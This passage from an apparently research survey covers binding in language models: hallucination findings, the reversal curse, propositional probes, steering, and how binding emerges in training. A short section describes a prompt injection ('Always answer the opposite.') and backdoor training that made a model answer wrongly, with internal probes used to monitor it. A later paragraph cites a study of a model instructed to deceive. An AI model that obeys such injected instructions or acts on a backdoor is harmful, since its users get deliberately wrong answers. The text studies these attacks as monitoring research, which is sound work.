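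*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* looked at summaries of written reports on operations to remove blood clots from the brain's arteries after a stroke. Hallucination rates were between 23% and 25%. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and naming the wrong reopened vessel for another 31%. A wrong side is a binding failure if the report mentions both sides and the model picks the wrong one, but not if the report mentions only the left and the model writes "right". At least some errors were inventions, since one model described an artery that the report's findings never mentioned.

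Overall hallucination rates are even less informative about binding. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. They judged 1.47% to be hallucinated, and 44% of those to be serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The overall rate doesn't distinguish a symptom that nobody mentioned from one that the patient's mother had and the model attributed to the patient.

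Citations raise the same question, since a citation binds a claim to a source. *DeepTRACE* audits AI search tools by recording which sources each statement cites and which ones actually support it. Records like these could distinguish claims supported by a different listed source from claims supported by no source. Only the first kind could be binding failures, and even those might not be, because the tool might have attached the citation in a separate step.

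A proper test would start from a transcript that people had checked, to rule out speaker-label errors. Researchers would write two versions of each consultation, one in which only the patient's history comes up and one in which a relative also describes a similar history of their own. If the model attributed the relative's illness to the patient only in the second version, it probably confused the two people. Repeating the test with the histories swapped would show whether the model was only guessing which illness suits which person.

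### The reversal curse

In the examples so far, the prompt has always contained the right pair, but models also fail to use pairs they learnt in training. In the reversal curse, a model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that this failure stems from the same problem that prompted older worries about binding, and propose two causes.

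They call the first problem inconsistency. When Mary Stone is the subject of a sentence, the lower layers build a vector for her from the tokens of her name. When she is the answer, the upper layers build a vector that predicts her name. If these two vectors are largely unrelated, learning that Tom's wife is Mary changes Mary-as-answer but not Mary-as-subject. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar complaint about networks with separate units for John-as-agent and John-as-patient.

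The second cause is entanglement. A network can't adjust its vector for one person directly. It has to adjust weights that produce the vectors for other people too. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two people in the same training step, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the activity of the hidden units that produce them, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ the gradients of the training loss, which point away from the desired changes. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ held fixed, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ by

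$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 g_a - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,g_b$$

The first term is the change required for $a$. The second is a share of the change required for $b$, and it disappears only if the two names activate different hidden units. The share is $\alpha\cdot\beta/\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$, which has the same form as Smolensky's crosstalk between roles, except that the interference happens during learning instead of reading. Learning about two people called Mary would cause more interference than learning about Mary and Tom, even if the two Marys had only their name in common.

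### Removing the two causes

Wang and Sun trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. For one group of people, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so the models could learn that "wife" reverses "husband". For a second group, it contained only one direction, and the researchers tested the models on the other.

The first experiment used a single vector for each person and relation instead of names. The models learnt to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. So neither the transformer architecture nor next-item prediction makes reversal impossible.

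In the next experiment, each person had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and ten people shared each token. Standard transformers now got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, however many layers they had.

To remove the inconsistency, Wang and Sun changed what the model predicts. Their design follows Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A lower part of the network, the recognition module, turns each name into a vector. The upper part then predicts the answer's vector instead of the tokens of its name. Training pulls this prediction towards the recognition module's vector for the right person and away from its vectors for other people in the same batch. The design therefore gives Mary the same vector whether she is the subject or the answer.

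This model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.86 with one layer in each part, but only 0.23 with three recognition layers and 18 layers above them. Wang and Sun expected deeper models to do worse, because entanglement should build up from layer to layer. Scores also fell as more people shared each name token, and with 20 people per token, some deeper models scored almost zero.

To reduce the entanglement, they replaced the last MLP layer of the recognition module with a memory layer, which improved results a great deal. A memory layer is very wide, but only a few of its units are active at once, so two names rarely activate the same ones. Widening the ordinary layers to nearly as many parameters helped only slightly, so the benefit didn't come from size alone. But a standard transformer with a memory layer still failed completely as long as it predicted names. In these experiments, inconsistency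 is the main obstacle, and entanglement matters once inconsistency is removed.

Removing the two problems was enough to make reversal possible in a small model, but the experiments don't show that the same problems cause the reversal curse in large language models, whose internal vectors Wang and Sun did not examine. Both solutions also rely on detailed knowledge of the task. The JEPA design must be given the position of each name in the text, and the memory layer assumes that each name belongs to a different person, so it would hinder a model that had to learn that two names refer to the same person.

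Wang and Sun use "binding" to mean connecting different representations of the same person across the network, rather than keeping different people apart within one description. A model could be good at one and bad at the other. Given "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" in a prompt, models can answer both "What does Ann love?" and "Who loves pie?", because they can attend to the sentence and start from either the person or the food. A model that learnt a fact in training has no such sentence to attend to. If it names the wrong husband for Mary Stone, it hasn't mispaired anything in its input, and the simplest remedy is to put the sentence about Tom Smith in the prompt.

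## Can the correct binding be recovered from inside the model?

A tool that could read role-filler pairs from a model's internal vectors might catch binding failures by comparing those pairs with the model's answer. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a tool that turns these vectors into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), without asking the model any questions.

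### From vectors to propositions

A propositional probe runs four linear probes at every token, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each linear probe outputs either a word from its list or nothing. The propositional probe then uses the binding tags to match attributes to names.

Earlier experiments had measured only the differences between tags. That is enough to swap two pairs, but not to tell whether a particular name and food match. Feng and colleagues therefore remove the tags and look for edits that restore the binding. For "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", the procedure is:

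1. Move the tags on the two names to their midpoint, and do the same for the two foods. The model can no longer match them, so the right answer gets a probability of about 0.5.
2. Add a vector $x$ at "Ann" and subtract it at "Pete". Add a vector $y$ at "pie" and subtract it at "jam".
3. Ask what each person loves, and let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the right answer.

Changing only the names has no effect on average, because the two foods still have the same tag. $F$ rises above 0.5 only when $x$ and $y$ match. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, captures this for small changes:

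$$F(x,y) \approx 0.5 + x^{\top} H y, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\, \partial y_j}$$

Out of 5,120 dimensions, they keep the 50 directions with the strongest effect, which they call the binding subspace. The score for how well the tokens $s$ and $t$ match is

$$d(s,t) = z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} z_t$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the tokens' vectors, $U$ contains the 50 directions and $S$ their strengths. The tool gives each attribute to the name with the highest score.

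Swapping this subspace between two names also swapped their attributes, even in texts about three people, though the researchers had found the subspace using texts about two. But in a three-person text, the score did not clearly separate the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method may be too noisy for more than two people. This is a serious limit because models make most of their binding errors in longer lists.

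The tests used Tulu 2 13B and texts that gave a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two people. The researchers trained the probes only on fixed templates, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. The table gives the share of texts with all six facts right and the overlap between the tool's list of statements and the true list, which is the number of statements in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

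| Text | Overlap: questions | Overlap: probes | All six right: questions | All six right: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 97% |
| Short story | 0.98 | 0.90 | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish translation | 0.78 | 0.78 | 40% | 26% |
| Short story after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish, after backdoor training | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0% | 9% |

On ordinary texts, the overlap was within 10% of what direct questions achieved, but the probes got every fact right much less often. Much of that gap seems to come from errors in finding the words. The four word probes were each right in 85% to 99% of the stories, so if their errors were independent, all four would be right in only 68%.

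The binding score clearly contributes. When the researchers replaced its 50 directions with random ones, the overlap on template texts fell to 0.33. Assigning attributes by coin toss would give about the same overlap, because with three of six attributes correct, the two lists share three of nine distinct statements.

### Wrong answers on purpose

In the last two rows of the table, the probes were more faithful to the text than the model's answers were. In one case, the prompt began with an instruction to answer the opposite, as a prompt injection might. In the other, Feng and colleagues had trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, to imitate a backdoor.

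These results are useful for monitoring a model that someone has tampered with, but we learn little from them about binding failures. A model that follows an instruction to answer the opposite generally needs the correct pair in order to avoid giving it, so it is unsurprising that the pair can still be recovered from inside the model.

The third case is closer to an ordinary mistake. The texts stated the gender and occupation of two people, and the model was more accurate when each person's gender and occupation fit a stereotype. The probes showed the same bias, but much less. So the stereotype seems to affect both how the model binds the words and how it answers afterwards, and a probe can avoid only the second effect.

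### Reading the answer when the model gets it wrong

Ravulapalli and colleagues studied naturally occurring errors. In their task, described earlier, a model must recall which of eight action words goes with a given noun. They tested 16 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. Each run had 600 trials, split equally between training the probe, choosing the layer, and measuring the results.

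On the trials that a model got wrong, the probe identified the right action roughly a third of the time, on average 19.6 percentage points above the guessing rate of 12.5% (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6). It identified the right action in 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors and 64% of Pythia-1.4B's, but only 9% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's and 8% of Pythia-410M's, which is no better than guessing.

The average covers 14 models and excludes the two most accurate, which made too few errors to measure. Qwen2.5-14B got only about four of 200 test trials wrong. Among the other models, the more accurate ones tended to have more readable errors, but that trend may not continue in models that rarely fail.

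In the control described earlier, which keeps the pairs fixed and changes only the question, the probes were on average 37 percentage points more accurate than guessing. In a separate replication with four pairs, when only the noun in the question changed, the probe predicted the new noun's action 73% to 87% of the time and the old noun's action 10% to 13% of the time. But this control includes questions that the models answer correctly, so it doesn't show how well the probes recover the binding when the models answer incorrectly.

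An average of about 32% could arise in two ways. The right action might be perfectly readable in 22% of the errors, with the probe at chance in the rest. Or every error might retain only enough information to narrow eight candidates to about three, as an imprecise positional pointer would, so no single error would contain the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues note that their measurement is an average and can't identify any particular error as readable.

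### Flagging errors by disagreement

The probe's confidence is a poor warning sign by itself. If it is 90% sure of "jam" and the model answers "pie", high confidence goes with a wrong answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore attach a sign to it:

$$c = \begin{cases} +\,p & \text{if the probe and the model agree} \\ -\,p & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probe's confidence. In the example, the score is −0.9. Had the model answered "jam", it would have been +0.9.

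They measured this signed disagreement score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Its AUROC was on average 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the lead of its top answer over the next. Unsigned probe confidence gained only 0.003. The signed score's advantage over the model's confidence also held when the researchers changed the words, the filler or the amount of filler without retraining the probe.

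Output entropy is a stronger baseline, and the score's average lead over it was too small to rule out chance. The score beat entropy by 0.183 on Pythia-1.4B but did worse by 0.117 on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where the probe could barely decode the binding. Entropy is usually the better first choice because it needs neither labelled examples nor access to the internal vectors.

Other studies of error detection have found similarly small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal vectors to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06, depending on the task and model.

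### Steering towards the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried to correct the errors, in a version of the task with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. For each possible answer $c$, they computed $\mu_c$, the average vector at the end of the question over training trials with that answer. When the model gave the answer $e$ and the probe read $\hat{c}$, they changed the vector to

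$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, which is a push half as long as the vector itself. If the probe and the model agreed, they changed nothing. The procedure never uses the true answer, except in a control that replaces the probe's answer with it (last column).

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Right answers kept | Errors repaired using the true answer |
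|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

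Accuracy rose by 16.8 points on average. Random vectors of the same length repaired only 2% to 18% of the errors, so the direction matters.

Steering also made some right answers wrong, because the probe sometimes misreads a binding that the model has handled correctly. In 400 test trials, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 46 right answers and gained about 84. For Qwen2.5-14B, the losses and gains almost cancelled out, because the model was already right nine times out of ten and had few errors to fix.

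In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, by contrast, the vector the researchers edited apparently has little control over the answer. Even steering towards the true answer repaired only 18% of the model's errors, so a better probe would not have helped much. The replication found the same in four small models outside the Pythia family, where this steering repaired at most 38% of errors.

Each $\mu_c$ is an average over trials with the same answer, so the steering edit effectively writes the probe's chosen word into the vector. Printing the probe's answer would use the same information. The experiment shows that the probe's choices are often better than the model's and that later layers respond to them, but it doesn't show that steering changes the stored pairs. The researchers also tried putting the probe's pair back into the prompt, much as Karim and colleagues restated pairs, and this helped five of six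 models.

### Errors that resisted correction

Several other studies from 2026 found that probes could detect errors but steering could not reliably fix them. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short clinical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that called for urgent action. The model flagged 45% of the hazards, but a linear probe distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

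Basu and colleagues tested four correction methods. The best added a vector that pointed from missed hazards towards detected ones. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 of 79 misses and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections. In a different model, Steerling-8B, changing medical concepts built into the network corrected 17 of 85 misses but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than changing random concepts. A third method, which amplified features associated with hazards, changed no decisions. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the edit may also have been too weak.

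The gap between the probe and the model is smaller than it looks. The researchers detected urgent advice by searching for keywords, and a better search raised the model's score from 45% to 73%. The probe could also have relied on differences between the two sources of cases. Doctors wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazards, compared with 6% of the real patient messages that made up the other half. A probe that only distinguished the two sources would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

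*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on trivia questions. Just before the model began to answer, they added a single direction to its activations, pointing from wrong answers towards right ones. This corrected no errors in any model at any of six strengths. It also corrected none when they sampled the answers at random, which is strange because random sampling would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones by luck.

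*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports the most careful negative result. It tested steering on medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. None of the 29 versions of steering reliably helped, although the same code changed how often the model refused requests, so the edits were taking effect. About 88% of the direction associated with these errors overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and removing the direction reduced accuracy by 3.6 points. A small trained network that made a different edit for each vector raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

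The studies differ in almost every respect that matters:

| Study | Task | What the added vector encodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Pairs stated in the prompt | A particular answer, chosen for each trial | 16.8 points more accurate on average |
| Basu and colleagues | Urgent or routine clinical case | "Detected hazard", the same for every case | 24% of misses corrected at best |
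| Roy and colleagues | Trivia from memory | "Right answer", the same for every question | No errors corrected |
| Liu | Medical reasoning | "Right answer", the same for each type of error | No reliable gain |

An edit that pushes a model towards correct answers in general doesn't specify which city or drug to name, and it can't supply a fact the model never learnt. Ravulapalli and colleagues' vectors contain the answer, so their success doesn't contradict the failures that Roy and Liu report. The clinical cases are harder to explain this way, because there are only two possible decisions and one direction is enough to specify "urgent".

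The strength of the steering may also matter. Liu's steering changes were typically about 17% as long as the vectors they were applied to, compared with 50% for Ravulapalli and colleagues. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of steering on the same task. Together, the results support steering towards a specific answer in simple binding tasks, but give little reason to expect that steering along a general "truth" direction will fix errors elsewhere.

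Even where it couldn't correct errors, Liu's probe helped decide when to withhold an answer. Answering only the 60% of questions on which the probe was most confident raised accuracy by 5.5 points.

### Did the model know the answer?

When a model gives the wrong answer, a simple linear probe can sometimes still recover the correct pair from a single vector at the end of the question. This is interesting only because the probe is so simple and uses just one vector, since the prompt itself contains the pair. For the same reason, we should be cautious about concluding, as researchers often do, that the model knew the answer but failed to say it.

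Even then, the model may not use the information the probe decodes. Tiwari and colleagues removed small sets of features from Gemma-2-9B while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The unused prior-entity slot in Qwen3-32B is a similar case for binding.

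The phrase also implies that the model's output contains less information than its internal vectors. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this in Pythia-1.4B by training one classifier on the final vector and another on the scores the model gave the 25 possible answers. On 193 errors with unfamiliar wording, the vector classifier was right 14% of the time and the score classifier 18%. This gives no sign that information is lost between the vector and the scores, but it is weak evidence either way because guessing among the six listed answers would be right 17% of the time.

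For knowledge that comes from training, output-based methods are usually at least as accurate as a probe. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on three sets of knowledge questions in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* A direction computed from internal vectors was less accurate than the best output-based method in all 36 combinations of model and question set. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the direction did better in 11 of the 12 models.

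Correct bindings may be easier to recover from inside the model than correct facts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model need not represent that. But a misbound answer is wrong about the prompt, which the model has just processed.

That advantage seems to disappear when a binding changes. When a later instruction overwrote a pair, Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe recovered the new binding on only 31% of Pythia-1.4B's errors, close to what guessing among the listed items would give. It did no better (28%) when a pair applied only within a stated part of the text. Explaining the overwriting rule in the prompt didn't help the model.

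This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models don't keep an up-to-date list of what is where. But a linear probe can miss information that is present. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) compared probes on summary vectors from image models. Linear probes recovered the least about which features belonged together, while probes that could multiply pairs of components recovered most of what a deep network could. Nobody has reported running such probes on overwritten bindings in text, so the updated pair may be missing from the vector, or it may be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

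## What in training makes a model able to bind?

Transformers develop ordering IDs, pointers and lookups during training, without engineers building them in. The cause could be the network's architecture, its training data, or both. To separate the two, researchers train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, where they control every example. Several of these tasks use abstract rules, which require a form of binding because each role's filler changes from example to example.

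### Three kinds of attention head

In an ABA sequence, the third word repeats the first, as in "cup tree cup". In an ABB sequence, it repeats the second, as in "cup tree tree". A and B are the roles, and the words are the fillers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a rule and the first two words of a third:

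*cup tree cup, lamp fish lamp, road milk*

The next word should be "road". The model got 95% of such problems right, although the researchers chose the words at random, so no association between them could help. Three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, find the repetition. At the second "cup", they attend to the first one and copy its place in the example, which marks the word as an A.
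2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third word of each complete example and predict that the next word should also be an A.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, look up which word is the A in the unfinished example and copy "road" into the answer.

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues used a second text with the other rule: "tree cup cup, fish lamp lamp, milk road". The third word of each example is the same as before, and the answer is still "road", but these words are now Bs. Transplanting the outputs of the relevant heads from this text into the first one shifted the model towards "milk", which is wrong for both texts. The transplant must therefore have carried the role, since "milk" is the B in the first text's unfinished example.

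Removing the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the weakest heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all the heads were gone. But the roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about it.

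### Swapping a role in networks trained from scratch

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small on a shorter version of the task, with one complete example. Given "cup tree cup lamp fish", the network should answer "lamp". The networks developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. Instead, the later layers gradually rotated the vector at the last word until the part of it that determines the output contained the right answer. The experiments are therefore more about how a network infers a rule than about how Llama applies it.

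Their main measure is the flip rate. They average the vectors at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts to get $\bar e_A$, and over 1,000 matching ABB prompts to get $\bar e_B$. When the network reads a new ABA prompt, they change the vector $z$ at the third word, in every layer, to

$$\tilde z = z - \bar e_A + \bar e_B$$

For an ABB prompt, they do the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer the other rule requires, which in the example is "fish". A high rate means the network represents the role in much the same way whatever word fills it.

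| What the researchers varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Words in the vocabulary | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The results for the number of prompts are the least informative, because networks trained on too few prompts couldn't do the task at all. The networks trained with 100 words could do it, so their flip rate of 5% means they had found another way to solve it. Li and Webb attribute this to simple statistics of the words. With a small vocabulary, a network can also learn which rule each example follows. With 50 words there are 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible examples, so each appears about 400 times in two million training prompts. With 500 words there are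 499,000, and each appears about four times.

Small vocabularies delayed the abstract solution but didn't prevent it. When Li and Webb kept training the small-vocabulary networks long after the networks had mastered the task, the flip rate rose sharply. The comparison between two rules and ten is harder to interpret because the ten-rule examples were also longer, using five-word patterns such as ABABA.

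The experiment on tied words is the most relevant to ordinary language, where some words rarely change roles. In the extreme condition, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The network could then infer the rule from the third word alone, without comparing it with the first two. These networks scored near the maximum on ordinary test prompts, but with 100 words, they failed when Li and Webb used the A words as B and the B words as A.

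Networks with much larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even when every word had been tied to one role. A plausible reason is that the shortcut requires learning a role for each of thousands of words, while comparing the words requires only one rule.

The training curves for the tied-word experiment come from networks with 100 words. With no tied words, these networks have a flip rate of 98%, but networks in the vocabulary experiment had a flip rate of 5% on the same task. Longer training might explain the difference.

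### Does the network need attention?

Li and Webb then removed transformer features that seemed useful for handling symbols. One version had separate MLP weights for each position. Another used the same vector as query, key and value, so a head could no longer match on one vector and retrieve a different one. Both had flip rates of 100%. A third, which replaced the product of query and key with a small learned network, averaged about 90%.

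Finally, they trained a plain multilayer perceptron with no attention. It had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. With 10,000 words, it also answered the reversed prompts perfectly. This comes close to Marcus's challenge, because the network handled familiar words in roles they had never filled in training.

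Li and Webb's result doesn't refute Marcus's proof, which concerned networks with a separate unit for each word. Their perceptron gives a word the same learned vector wherever it occurs and reuses those vectors to choose its answer, so learning about one word can affect how the network treats another. Every test word had also appeared somewhere in training, unlike Marcus's "blicket".

The perceptron's task is also narrow. Its input is always five words in the same five places, and the answer is always the fourth or the fifth. A vector encoding "repeat the fourth word" would therefore produce the same flips as one encoding "the third word is an A". A low flip rate is also ambiguous, because adding an average difference works only if the role is roughly a fixed shift. Zhou's experiments on Llama showed that a state can determine which fact a model retrieves without having that form.

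Other evidence also suggests that the structure doesn't depend on a single architecture. McCoy and colleagues found that tensor products closely approximate the vectors in perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers trained to manipulate lists.

### Binding entities to attributes

Li and Webb also tested binding in the form that most language model research uses. Each prompt lists two entities with their attributes, then repeats one entity, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". They averaged the vectors at the final word when it named the first entity, and separately when it named the second. They then swapped one average for the other and checked whether the network gave the other entity's attribute.

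The results resembled those for abstract rules. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five words and near 100% with larger ones. Transformers and perceptrons both reached 100%. When every word served only as an entity or only as an attribute, the rate fell to 44%.

Li and Webb describe the vectors they swapped as binding IDs, but one of their own tests shows that in this task a binding ID is just "first pair" or "second pair". They compared "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" with "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice", where the answer to both is "friendly". Transplanting the output of certain heads from the first prompt into the second pushed the network towards "tall", the attribute of whoever came first. The network had learnt the positional lookup that language models also use for short lists. Two pairs are too few to show whether diverse data would also produce the lexical and reflexive lookups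 that models need for long lists.

### Shortcuts that remain after training

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a transformer with 37.8 million parameters as it learnt to bind. The model read programs with 16 assignments and had to report the value of one variable. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. The model had to follow up to four such steps among many irrelevant lines.

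The network learnt in three phases in all six training runs. At first it learnt only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because the network gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later, it learnt to follow the chains and got over 99.9% right.

By then, the network stored variable names and numbers in separate parts of its vectors. Replacing only the part for the number changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases, and replacing only the part for the name did so in 87%. It also worked with combinations of variables and numbers that the researchers had left out of training.

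The network kept its first-line shortcut after learning the general method. When the answer was on the first line, the earliest layers still copied it to the end of the program. This did not reduce accuracy on programs of the usual length. On much shorter or longer programs, accuracy stayed high when the answer was further down but fell sharply when it was on the first line, which had been the easiest case in training.

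The general method worked well beyond the training data, on chains of up to 13 steps. This is surprising because patching suggested that the network follows a chain through successive layers, and it has only 12 layers. It may combine steps in a way that those experiments didn't reveal.

To learn the general method, the networks needed training data that was too hard for shortcuts. In early trials with fewer irrelevant chains, they learnt shortcuts such as giving the value from the longest chain, so Wu and colleagues designed their programs to contain several long chains.

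### Can pictures improve binding in text?

Models can also learn to use position as a shortcut. In the workshop paper *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on prompts that listed coloured shapes and then gave each shape a label. When asked about "red", a network had to find the red shape and then that shape's label. Networks trained on text with up to eight objects were perfect on lists of that length but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones. Patching showed that they relied almost entirely on position.

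The researchers then trained the networks on the same task with pictures instead of written descriptions, and afterwards returned to text. A shape can be anywhere in a picture, so the networks can't infer its label from its place in the sequence of image tokens. After this training, the networks matched items by their content instead of their position, even in text. Buzeta and colleagues call this symbolic binding, and it corresponds to the lexical mechanism in longer lists.

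| Training | Accuracy on longer lists of text |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with meaningless tokens between pairs | 57.5% |
| Text, then pictures, then text | 69.5% |
| The same, followed by text with meaningless tokens | 83.6% |

The meaningless tokens were a control for input length. Pictures take up many positions, so they might have helped only by exposing the networks to longer inputs. Since the networks trained with pictures did better than those trained with meaningless tokens, the researchers conclude that the benefit of pictures goes beyond input length.

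The table's comparison mixes the effect of pictures with the effect of other training. According to the appendix, the networks had already completed the training with meaningless tokens before they saw any pictures, and they had also practised matching colours with shapes in text. Part of the gain over text-only training must therefore come from something other than the pictures. A fair control would give a network the same extra practice without pictures.

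Released models show a similar pattern. On a two-step text task, the average score rose from 48.2% for the text-only version of Qwen3 to 63.5% for the version that can process images. The score rose from 34.5% to 39.9% for Qwen2.5 and only from 30.6% to 30.8% for Qwen2. In each generation, the version with vision relied somewhat more on content relative to position. The versions may also differ in training unrelated to images, so this comparison can't establish that training on images caused these differences.

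### Code in the training data

Before these experiments, the main hypothesis was that models learn to bind from computer code. Programs constantly assign values to variables and change them, and the GPT-3.5 models that did best on Kim and Schuster's box task had trained on a lot of code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* tested this hypothesis by comparing open models with versions trained further on code.

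The code versions were clearly better for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains were small for Llama 2 at 7 billion and for Gemma. Extra training on mathematics made little difference, but the mathematical datasets were often much smaller. The experiment also had no models trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text, so it can't separate the effect of code from that of more training.

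Drożdż and Heilbron have since weakened the case that code is essential. They gave models short stories about people moving objects and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation. Even Pythia-410M matched human readers on this test. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly natural language, while Code Llama was trained on 500 billion additional tokens of code and related data. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "pothlard" changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points across the models they tested. But Pythia's training data include some code, so they could not determine whether a model would learn to track objects without code.

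### What this means for the classic dispute

The experiments suggest that a network can learn to bind without a built-in mechanism for it. Li and Webb's perceptron has no such mechanism, yet it learnt to apply a rule to words in new roles. A transformer's separate keys and values give it something close to addressable memory, but in these tasks that only made learning faster.

Architecture doesn't guarantee binding either. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which new architectures failed to generalise systematically even after training on perfectly systematic data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that image models didn't get better at recognising new combinations of concepts when trained on more examples of the same combinations, but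 did when trained on a greater variety of concepts and combinations.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all this, because they never denied that a network could learn to implement symbols. Yang and colleagues likewise read their own results as evidence against innate symbols but for symbols of some kind. Griffiths and colleagues argue instead that symbols describe the problem a network learns to solve, since language and code come from systems with symbolic rules, while the network's own processing may only approximate them. The first-line shortcut and the traces of particular words in Llama's roles fit this view better than the view that the network implements a clean symbol system.

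The small experiments don't show that ordinary text is enough for systematic binding. Every example in their training data is a problem that requires binding, with random words and a correct answer. In ordinary text, a model can often guess the roles from the words alone, because a person can love a pie but a pie can't love a person. Large language models do learn to bind, but their training data mix prose with code, lists and tables. They also train on trillions of tokens, while Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner gets 10 to 100 million words. To find out what prose contributes, researchers would have to train matched models with and without the code, lists and tables, then test them on words in roles that those words never filled in the training text.

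## Do binding failures shrink as models grow?

Binding failures could shrink in three senses. A larger model might make fewer mistakes on the same short list, handle a longer list before its recall collapses, or give the right answer every time, however people word the question. Improvement in one of these doesn't guarantee improvement in the others.

In the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the benefit of size depends heavily on the test. When Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities of two continuations of a story, accuracy rose steadily with size, from 53.5% to 89.6% (guessing would give 50%). But on lists of pairs, *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* found that recall collapsed at 3 pairs in the model with 410 million parameters and at 4 pairs in the one with 12 billion.

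### Errors on a short list

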